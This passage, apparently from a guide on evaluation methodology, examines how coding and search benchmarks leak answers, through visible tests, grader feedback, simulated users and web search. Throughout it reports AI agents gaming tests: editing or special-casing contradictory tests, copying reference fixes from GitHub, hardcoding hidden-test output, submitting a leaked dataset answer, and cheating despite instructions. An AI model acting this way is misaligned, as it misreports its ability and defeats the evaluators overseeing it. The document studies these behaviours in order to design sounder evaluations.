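With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 patches passed their generated tests after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Among the 229 patches that passed without revision, Ahmed and colleagues report a failure rate of 21.8%, and the corresponding rate for GPT-4o was 33.0%. They call all of these cases overfitting, but the unrevised patches came from a program that had not seen the generated tests, so those two rates mainly measure how often a generated test misses a faulty patch. The 14 failures among the revised patches are better evidence of fitting, though these patches were also for harder tasks that the first attempt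 had got wrong.

They then gave the revision loop the real hidden tests. Claude resolved 243 tasks, up from 229, a gain of about three percentage points. These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's table, which counts only 223 patches that passed the revealed tests. Of those, 13 (5.8%) broke something that had worked before, as did 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%). An evaluator who shows the fail-to-pass tests should therefore still include the pass-to-pass tests in the grade.

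A gain of three points is small compared with the result of Li and colleagues, whose agents solved nearly three times as many tasks when they had the fail-to-pass tests. The difference probably comes from when the models received the tests. Li and colleagues' agents had them from the start and could explore the whole repository. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the model mostly revised functions that an earlier program had already selected.

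Fitting code to visible tests doesn't guarantee a higher score. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) classified how one of its models behaved during training on repair tasks. The model overfitted to visible tests in 30% of its attempts, and 51.62% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. The model may have fitted its code to the tests when it was already struggling, so these figures don't show that overfitting caused the failures. But because the overfitted attempts succeeded less often, looking for suspiciously high scores is a poor way to find overfitting.

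### Tests that the agent can read but not change

*ImpossibleBench* measures how far models will go to pass a visible test. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the task's description, for example by changing an expected value from 2 to 3, so that a correct solution would fail. They told the models to follow the description if the two conflicted. Any pass therefore meant that the model had broken the instructions, whether by changing the tests, special-casing their inputs or using a more elaborate trick.

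GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks of this kind but only 2.9% of similar tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The difference shows that its tendency to cheat depends heavily on the type of task. These percentages don't estimate how often it cheats on normal tasks, where an honest solution can pass.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference on LiveCodeBench. In a version with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of tasks when the prompt only told them not to modify the tests. When the prompt told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. A strict prompt helped much less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 66% under a looser prompt.

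Hiding the tests worked better. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating on the SWE-bench tasks fell almost to zero, but scores on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell too. Some of that drop may be a real loss, because the tests clarify vague issues, and some may come from removing passes the models hadn't earned.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them and restored the ordinary scores. This was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. But read-only tests still reveal the answers, so a model can write code that special-cases them. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible. For a benchmark score, hiding them is safer.

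An evaluator who wants to study test-driven development can show the agent some tests and grade it with others. The agent gets tests that a developer might plausibly have, and the harness grades with a different set that covers the same requirements with other inputs. In the bill-splitting example, the agent would see the test with 1,000 cents and the harness would keep the one with 1,001. The special-cased patch would pass the first and fail the second, while a patch from an agent that used the visible test to understand the rule would pass both.

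An agent that can't see the scoring tests should still be able to run the project's existing tests and write its own. Shi (2026), in the talk *DeepSWE*, reports that the SWE-Bench Pro prompt told agents that the tests were already taken care of and that they didn't need to write new ones. In the runs Datacurve examined, this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from checking their own work. DeepSWE's prompts don't mention writing tests, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 wrote their own tests in most runs.

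## Giving feedback and hints without giving the answer

An evaluator who keeps the hidden tests out of the container can still leak the answer by telling the model how it is doing. Any reply that depends on the oracle reveals some information about it, even if the reply is a single word.

### What "wrong, try again" reveals

Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject is answering a question with four options. They guess, never repeating an option, and the evaluator replies "wrong, try again" until they choose the right one.

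| Attempt | Options left | Chance of being right on this attempt | Chance of having been right by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

On a four-option question, a random guesser is right on the first attempt 25% of the time. If told "wrong", the guesser rules out that option and tries another. This second attempt is needed 75% of the time and succeeds a third of the time, which adds 25 points. The third and fourth attempts add 25 points each, since three wrong answers leave only the correct one. An evaluator who recorded only the final answers would report a perfect score. Even a guesser who forgot every earlier attempt would reach 68% after four.

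More informative feedback reveals the answer in fewer attempts. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, replying "wrong" rules out only the number guessed, while replying "too high" or "too low" lets a model find the answer within ten attempts by halving the range each time.

A real bug has far too many possible patches for blind guessing to produce a working one. But a model is often choosing between two or three reasonable patches, and telling it whether the hidden tests passed can reveal which one is right. In the bill-splitting example, the complaint doesn't say who pays the extra cent. If a model charges it to the last person and is told that the hidden test failed, it will probably try the first person next.

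### When the answer key decides when to stop

Several early studies of self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, reported large gains on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key.

Each model answered a question, criticized its answer and then answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the harness checked each answer against the key and stopped as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model got no help from the key, and its last answer counted. The table shows accuracy in per cent on school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

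| Model and benchmark | First answer | Key decides when to stop | No key, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

When the harness uses the answer key to decide which answers the model should retry, a score can't fall, because the harness keeps every right answer and gives the model up to two more tries at each wrong one. Without the key, all six scores fell, because the models sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones and couldn't reliably tell which were right.

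The size of the drop depends on the model and the prompt. One prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. When Huang and colleagues tried three other prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, it lost between half a point and three points after two rounds. They tested it on 200 questions per benchmark, so half a point is one question. Llama-2 lost more than 20 points with each of those three prompts.

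The first version of the paper includes a guessing baseline that makes the role of the key plain. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Huang and colleagues kept the model's first answer and the rule for stopping, but replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried. If *x* is the accuracy so far and *m* is the number of untried options, the next guess raises the expected accuracy to

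*x* + (1 − *x*)/*m*

Here *m* is 4 for the first guess and 3 for the second. (The paper's printed formula starts from 5, but its results match a start from 4.) Two guesses among four options correct half of the errors on average. GPT-3.5 began with 24.2% of its answers wrong, so guessing raises its accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached by revising its answers. GPT-4 began with 18% wrong, so guessing raises its accuracy to 91.0%, compared with 85.5% from revising. After four rounds of guessing, both would score 100%.

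Telling a model whether its answer is correct can be legitimate when its users would have the same information. A programmer with a set of tests can run them and stop when they pass, and Huang and colleagues accept this kind of feedback for code. But someone who asks a model to solve a maths problem usually has no answer key, so a score that relied on one doesn't predict how well the model will do for that person.

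Later work has narrowed the pessimistic conclusion about self-correction, but it does not show that the old scores were valid. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reports that self-correction works when models have reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for the purpose. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, examined eight small reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often check their work. The researchers interrupted wrong solutions partway through and inserted either a prompt to double-check, relevant information that did not state the answer, or information from an unrelated problem.

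For some of these solutions, the model failed every time it continued from the same point. In those cases, the prompt to double-check helped modestly, the relevant information helped much more, and the unrelated information did little. Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection mainly helps a model settle on a solution it could already find. A model can therefore correct some mistakes unaided, but an evaluator who supplies "relevant information" may be supplying the part of the solution that the model could not have found.

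### Guiding with one set of tests and scoring with another

Repair agents need feedback, since programmers can normally run code as they work. The danger is in using the same evidence to guide a patch and then to judge it. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) calls this the oracle-reuse problem and presents a design that avoids it while still allowing plenty of feedback.

The system repairs known security vulnerabilities, starting from a description of the weakness and the relevant places in the code.

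1. One agent, the exploiter, writes a demonstration, which is a runnable check that shows the vulnerability is real.
2. A second agent, the patcher, changes the program until the demonstration no longer succeeds.
3. The exploiter looks for another way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, the patcher has to block that too.
4. The cycle repeats for up to four rounds. The final patch must block every demonstration collected on the way and must not break the project's existing behaviour.
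5. After repair has ended, the harness mounts separate test suites that neither agent has seen, and these produce the score.

The harness runs each demonstration and records whether it succeeded, was blocked or gave no clear result, so the agents don't judge their own success. An unclear result earns no credit. The harness also stops the patcher from editing the demonstrations and the exploiter from weakening the program.

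The agents get feedback only from their own work on material they are allowed to see. They don't get the vulnerability's public identifier, the official fix, published attack details or the held-out suites, and they can't search the web. The description points them to relevant code, so this is an assisted setting, but every configuration in the comparison gets the same description.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the design on 101 vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects. In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the exploiter got past a patch that had already blocked the first demonstration. A system that stopped at the first success would have accepted all 41 patches. The harness confirmed each bypass by running it, but did not automatically check that it was a different route rather than a variation on an old one, so at most 41% of runs produced a distinct route. With three other models in both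 roles, the bypass rate ranged from 31% to 47%.

People wrote all the held-out tests. Some cover routes that the official fix closed, and others cover routes that it left open, which exist for 40 of the vulnerabilities. The table gives the average share of held-out tests that the patches blocked, counting zero when a system produced no acceptable patch.

| Evidence available during repair | Routes closed by the official fix | Routes left open by it |
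|---|---|---|
| Description only, one pass | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Description and one demonstration | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full system, with repeated attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The repeated attacks made a statistically detectable difference, but the first demonstration alone did not. In one case the first demonstration led to a worse patch, because the patcher concentrated on the route it showed and covered less than the one-pass patch did. On the first kind of test, the full system beat one-pass repair on 17 vulnerabilities, lost on three and tied on 81. It cost over four times as much, at $2.09 per vulnerability against $0.45.

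The patches that fell short best show why the separate suites are useful. The full system produced 98 accepted patches, each of which had blocked every demonstration from its own run. If those demonstrations had also been used for scoring, all 98 would have counted as complete, but only 76 blocked every held-out test of the first kind.

The gap was wider for LoopRepair, an earlier system that checks its patches against a single crashing input. It reported patches for 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities it attempted. Of the 39 on which the held-out tests gave a usable result, it fully closed the known routes on 10. The held-out tests were stricter than the check LoopRepair's designers used, so this doesn't contradict their results, but it shows that passing repeated checks on the same input is weak evidence of a complete fix.

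Separate suites cover only the routes that the people who wrote them thought of. The models may also have memorized public fixes during training, which could raise every score in the table. Memorization is less likely to explain the differences between the rows, because the same model produced all three.

### Hint writers that have seen the answer

Feedback is harder to control when a model writes it freely. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to write hints for larger models that answer four-option questions about photographs. Each hint goes into the larger model's prompt and is meant to direct its attention to the right details without revealing the answer.

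The risk of a leak comes from the training material. To produce examples, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answer, the reasoning behind it and the larger model's mistake, and asked for a hint that would correct the mistake. A second copy of GPT-5 edited the hints. The trained hint writer receives only the photograph, the question and the name of the model it is helping, so it can't copy answers from the test's answer key. It might still have learned to state its own best guess at the answer.

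The audit had three parts:

- **Editing.** The editor required changes to 8.4% of the first proposals, and 2.6% of all proposed hints still broke its rules at the end and were thrown out. These are not leak rates, because the editor also enforced rules about style, such as a ban on expressions of certainty.
- **Reading by hand.** The researchers read 100 random test hints beside their questions and options and found none that revealed or implied the answer. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.
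- **Text-only probes.** They trained small language models to pick the correct option without the photograph or the question. With the options alone, the probes were right 24.6% to 27.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from chance. With the hint added, they were right 22.4% to 30.5% of the time, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

The probes check whether hints give the answer away by testing whether a reader who has never seen the picture can use them. The probes were small, and the confidence intervals for the less certain results reach almost 38%, so they could have missed a modest leak. A stronger reader might also extract more from the hints.

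The published examples give some reason to look further. In one, a photograph shows three people sitting in a fire department vehicle. The larger model had called them firefighters, but the correct option was "visitors". The hint was to look at their clothes to decide between firefighters and visitors. This leaves the choice open but reduces four options to two, which would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. The other two published hints also contrast the correct option with the model's earlier mistake.

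If most hints did this, a probe that could match the hint to the options should have scored close to 50%. Either these three successes are unusual or the probes were bad at matching hints to options. Counting how often a hint names the correct option would help show which.

Searching each hint for the answer's exact words is unreliable. Of these three examples, it would flag the hint about visitors, which doesn't reveal which option is right, and miss the one that says "waiting to cross" when the correct option is "awaiting greenlight".

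Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much such a search misses. A language model that knew the answers wrote hints for science questions, and 41 people reported whether each hint they received gave the answer away. When the search flagged a hint, the participants agreed 83.4% of the time, but it found only 7.5% of the hints they considered leaks. It missed other forms of the answer, such as "volcanic" for "volcano", and descriptions, such as "the first element on the periodic table" for hydrogen.

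Asking a language model to judge the hints was not much better. It found 18.3% of the leaks, and the participants agreed with only 26.6% of its flags. In one disagreement, the judge flagged hints for "aluminum" that mentioned the main component of bauxite, which the participant had not considered a giveaway. Many people don't know what bauxite is, but a language model almost certainly does. Auditing a model evaluation means checking what the tested model could infer, so the participants' opinions are an imperfect standard.

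Jangra and Muresan also compared hints written in advance with hints that adapted to a participant's wrong answers. Participants reported leaks in 15% of the prepared hints and 18% of the adaptive ones. The difference is small, but a helper who keeps responding to wrong answers could plausibly drift towards giving away the right one. Prepared hints are also easier to audit, because someone can read them all before the evaluation starts.

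Feedback on code can also leak the answer. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) uses a model as an expert that compares the tested model's program with the reference solution and suggests changes. To check for leaks, the researchers compared scores with this feedback to scores when the tested model was given the reference code itself. One model solved 70.0% of the tasks with the feedback and 97.9% with the code, and another solved 68.5% and 79.7%. These gaps are good evidence that the feedback didn't simply copy the solution, but they don't rule out partial leaks, which could raise a score substantially without bringing it to the level reached with the full code.

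The researchers also estimated leak rates by counting how often the feedback mentioned "ground truth code", their name for the reference solution. A mention shows that the expert is working from the solution, but the count would miss feedback that states the missing condition without saying where it came from, and such feedback would leak more.

### Simulated users

People often begin with a vague request and explain it when asked. To test whether a model asks good questions, evaluators have another model play the user. The simulated user needs an explanation of the request, and the easiest way to provide one is to give it the reference solution.

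*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025) found that simulated users sometimes leak information from the reference SQL query. Suppose a user asks for a count of "elderly people", and the reference query counts everyone over 65. If the tested model asks what "elderly" means, "over 65" is a fair reply. But if the simulated user also explains which tables to combine, it gives away part of the query that the model is supposed to write.

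Huo and colleagues split the simulated user's work into two steps to prevent this. A model first sorts the question into one of three types, and then the simulated user writes a reply.

| Type of question | What the simulated user may do |
|---|---|
| About an ambiguity that annotators marked in advance | Explain it, using the fragment of the reference query attached to it |
| Another reasonable request for clarification | Explain it, using a fragment that the software looks up |
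| An attempt to obtain the answer, or otherwise inappropriate | Refuse |

The replies still draw on the reference query, so a model could try to piece it together by asking many questions. Limiting the number of questions makes that harder. The conversational version of the benchmark caps them at the number of marked ambiguities plus a small allowance for the user's patience. GPT-5 completed only 8.67% of the tasks in that version, so the simulated user was evidently not routinely giving away solutions.

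A simulated user can't leak information it was never given. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tests whether assistants can work out a user's preferences, and its simulated user has a list of requests to make but no access to those preferences. When a task requires the simulated user to supply more information, it uses replies written in advance. This is safer than telling a model not to reveal information it has, but it suits only tasks where the evaluator can foresee what the tested model will need to ask.

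Lee and colleagues trained small models to consult larger ones. The larger model had no answer key but might have been able to solve the whole problem, so it saw only the small model's question, never the original problem. The software also rejected questions that copied too much of the problem's text.

When the simulated user does need private information, the evaluator can control when it is released and check the conversation afterwards. In *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with a user at the command line, the simulated user may reveal each piece of information only after a set condition is met. A permanent log records every message and every release. A separate model then audits the log for leaks, departures from the script, and claims about the working environment that the simulated user could not support. For two of the tested agents, Kimi K3 and Hy3, the simulated user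 passed at least 94.9% of the checks on following the script and on disclosure. Even with a pass rate this high, the evaluator should rescore the tasks in which the conversation went wrong.

### What to declare

A score obtained with feedback is interpretable only if the evaluator states four choices.

The **number of attempts** includes those made inside a system that returns a single answer. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of a model debate a maths problem. After two rounds, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But the copies had produced nine responses by then, and a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

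Some measures also need the oracle to choose among attempts. One is pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. The 4-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained solved 45.96% of a set of hard problems under pass@8, while its accuracy on a single attempt was 16.85%. Both figures are valid, but a user without the answer key can't simply pick the right attempt out of eight.

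The evaluator should publish the exact wording of the feedback, or the rules that generate it, and say which private material the helper could see. Feedback sometimes contains part of the task that the first prompt left out. In one earlier study, a model had to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt did not clearly say "all". Revision appeared to raise the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a newer version of GPT-3.5 used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

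*UserSWE* (2026) argues that an evaluator has to specify both what a simulated user reveals and how the user speaks. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests long coding sessions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with a neutral simulated user. With a fussy expert, the conversations had nearly twice as many turns, and the scores fell to 25.3% for GPT-5.5 and 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

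A run can end when the model decides to stop, when a time limit expires, or when the harness detects a correct answer. If the harness uses the scoring oracle to decide when to stop, the evaluator should report the first-attempt score beside the final one. The evaluator should also report both scores when a correct answer opens the next stage of a task, as in *BIRD-INTERACT*, because the model then learns that its first query was correct.

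A test is no longer unseen once its result influences any feedback the model receives during the run, even if the model never reads the test's code. The evaluator should list the tests used for feedback separately from those used for scoring.

For the bill-splitting task, a complete declaration could be short: "The agent may run the visible tests as often as it likes and sees their full output. It receives no other feedback. It may submit once, at any time within 50 minutes. The hidden tests run only on the submitted patch, and the agent never learns their results."

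## Controlling web access when the answer is public

An agent that can open web pages can look up the answer without any feedback from the evaluator. The developers' fix for an old bug is on GitHub, and the answers to a popular exam may be on dozens of websites, so cleaning the container doesn't remove them.

### Repair tasks with the web open and closed

At Cursor, Jain measured how often a strong agent looks up the fix. An auditing model read 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its "max" setting, which allows the most reasoning. The auditor had access to the task and everything the agent did, but not to whether the patch had passed, so that result couldn't influence its judgement. It found that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

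In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's Git history, which was still available because Cursor's images were older than SWE-bench's repair. Newer images would not have stopped the agent from looking up fixes on the web.

Some agents also found scoring material. One opened an online copy of SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and the gold patch. Another obtained the hidden test files and hardcoded the expected error message.

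Jain then ran the models in a strict harness, which sealed the Git history and blocked internet access except to package registries, the sites from which programmers download libraries. The table shows some of the results, with effort settings in brackets.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard run | Strict run | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
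| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
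| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The rankings changed too. Among the 18 configurations Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth in the standard runs to last in the strict runs. Opus 4.8 on low effort scored three points higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard runs but almost two points lower in the strict runs.

Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks, because it sells Composer 2.5 in competition with the other models in the table and promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from private code. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and Jain says that Cursor doesn't treat the model's standard score as reliable. The 63% is less certain than the scores, because Jain reports no comparison of the auditor's labels with human judgements.

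The strict harness blocked access to both the history and most of the web, so the drops in score don't show how much each contributed. Strict scores could be too low if agents lost access to documentation they needed. They could also be too high, because a package registry may hold a newer release of the project under repair, and CAISI had already caught agents installing such releases.

Anthropic reported a SWE-Bench Pro score of 69.2%, not 87.1%, according to Code Newsletter's *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.8, ElevenLabs drops Dubbing v2*. The gap between 87.1% and 73.0% comes from Cursor's setup, so it shouldn't be subtracted from Anthropic's score.

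Dan and colleagues saw the same behaviour while preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2. An unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it failed make up nearly 16% of the 731 tasks, although it may have failed some of them by chance.

Later runs on the revised benchmark showed much less of this. With the network open, 32 of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs (5%) contacted a site that hosts code, and 25 of those downloaded the task's own repository. That share is small, but 32 runs is far more than the two or so tasks that separate the best systems.

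### Questions that require a search

Some tests only work if the model has web access. BrowseComp, for example, has 1,266 questions whose answers a model must find on the web. The model should be able to read pages about a question's subject, but not a page that contains both the question and its answer.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave this form of answer leakage its usual name. They ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, and on two other sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. A short program checked the addresses of the pages each agent retrieved for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. It found copies for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% of GPQA. In one transcript, the agent worked out its own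 answer, noted that the dataset gave a different one, and submitted the dataset's answer.

Questions with a copy online may be easier or harder than the rest, so Han and colleagues reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, the drop changes the overall HLE score by at most half a point.

The true effect could be larger, since the program recognised only Hugging Face addresses that contained the test's name. Scores were lower when the researchers restricted the agents to pages dated before HLE's release, which suggests that later pages on other sites had helped. The 3% rate does not apply to search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never opened Hugging Face pages at the time.

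Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They ran the agent Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and recorded whether the search results listed a site likely to host the benchmark, whether a page contained the question or its source text without the answer, and whether a page contained both question and answer. The agent retrieved question and answer together for 507 of 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, which is drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and for 34 of 1,273 from MedQA, which is drawn from the US medical licensing exam.

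Only pages with the answer helped consistently. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time when it reached such a page and 79% one turn later. The researchers counted a missing provisional answer as wrong, so part of the increase came from the agent giving an answer where it had none before. A suspicious address in the results was a poor sign of cheating, since on MedMCQA and MedQA the agent did worse on the questions where one appeared.

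The study estimates score inflation of up to 4% on a set of 149 HLE questions. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no suspicious web address appeared. But the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. The rest of the difference may be because the questions where suspicious addresses appeared were easier.

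A model can also see many leaked answers without its score rising much, because a strong model may not need them. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing both the question and its answer, yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

Open search doesn't always expose the answer. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that searches the web and then writes a program simulating an environment. Its developers checked whether any ten consecutive words in all the text it retrieved also appeared in the reference programs. They found no match for any of the 32 tasks in the ByteSized32 benchmark. The check would miss a copy with different variable names, but the result makes large-scale copying unlikely.

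### Answers to BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered its published BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check of the transcripts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the check found 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic added the leaking pages to its block-list and reran the 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

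Anthropic found three more cases in its best single-agent result and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. If it had treated the 11 team answers the same way, the team score would have dropped to about 85.9%. Rerunning is fairer to the model, because some agents that come across a leaked answer could have found it without the leak.

A model can also work out that it is taking a test. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's findings, describes this as unsurprising, since capable models may learn to recognise questions that look like benchmark items. Once a model knows which test it is taking, it can search for the test instead of the facts. Hiding the benchmark's name offers little protection, because the style of a question reveals which benchmark it comes from.

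The same commentary also discusses how agents' searches leave traces on shared websites that later agents can find. If a site publishes its users' searches, for instance, an agent's queries could reveal parts of a question and its likely answer. Each evaluation would then make the next one less reliable. Han and colleagues raise a similar worry about publishing search logs, which helps outsiders check a result but also puts more copies of the questions online.

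### Forecasts of events that have already happened

A forecasting test asks for the probability of a future event. Waiting for the event can take months or years, so researchers often use backtesting, where they ask about an event whose outcome they already know and let the model use only information from before a cutoff date. Many enforce the cutoff with the date filter of an ordinary search engine.

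*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains why limiting search results by date fails. A website can update a page without changing its publication date. An old article can appear beside a sidebar of current headlines. The search engine may also have the wrong date. In one example, a search for "Nihon Hidankyo", a Japanese organisation, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

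In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured leakage from date-filtered searches using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the search cutoff to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the outcome.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
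|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the outcome | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the outcome | 41.0% | 54.8% |

For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so rechecking the date printed on the page would not have caught the leak.

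A page can even reveal the outcome by leaving something out. A model asked whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024 could infer the answer from a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

Newer questions leaked less, probably because websites had less time to edit the pages. About 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

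To see how the leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. With no search results, the model scored 0.244. With only clean pages, it scored 0.242, so legitimate research hardly helped. With only the pages that strongly indicated or stated the outcome, it scored 0.108.

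That improvement is probably larger than in an ordinary backtest. The researchers used 93 questions for which at least one page stated the outcome, and they gave the model only the leaking pages. In practice, a model would receive about five strongly leaking pages among more than 70 clean ones, and for many questions no page would state the outcome. The same model also rated the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreading could affect both the ratings and the forecasts.

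Cleaning old pages does not remove every trace of hindsight, because today's search engine still ranks them by what matters today. A page's position in the results can therefore hint at what happened later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

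Deleting pages that leak the answer can introduce a different error. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its author later corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading prediction. If the evaluator removes the article, the model never sees that prediction and may look better than it is.

Old statistics need the same care because they may have been revised. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest could use numbers that no investor had at the time. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for data as it stood on the forecast date.

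The choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator uses the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was "no". A model that knows the date of the test can deduce the answer without searching. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

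A system prompt can also leak information about future events. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app named the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, although the model's stated training cutoff was in November 2024. An evaluator who backtests through a consumer app may not know that the prompt contains such information.

### Telling the model not to look

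The easiest measure is to tell the model not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested this on 22 models in hacking challenges with published solutions. With no instruction, the models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up a solution. Under the strictest wording, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, they still tried in 8.5%. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found models taking prohibited shortcuts in its own cyber tests, even though each task had stated rules.

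An instruction is still worth including because it makes clear what the evaluator allows. But the harness has to enforce the rule, because if the models in a comparison differ in how well they obey it, the score will partly measure obedience.

### Choosing what to block

The main ways to enforce it differ in how much legitimate work they prevent.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What can still leak | Legitimate work it prevents |
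|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Every copy on the web | Copies inside the image | Reading documentation, downloading libraries, any web search |
| Allow-list | Every site not on the list | Answers on the listed sites | Using any other source |
| Block-list | Known sites and pages with the answer | Copies that nobody has found yet | Using anything else on the blocked sites |
| Frozen set of pages | Anything written or edited after the pages were saved | Answers in the saved pages, hindsight in the ranking | Opening a useful page that nobody saved |
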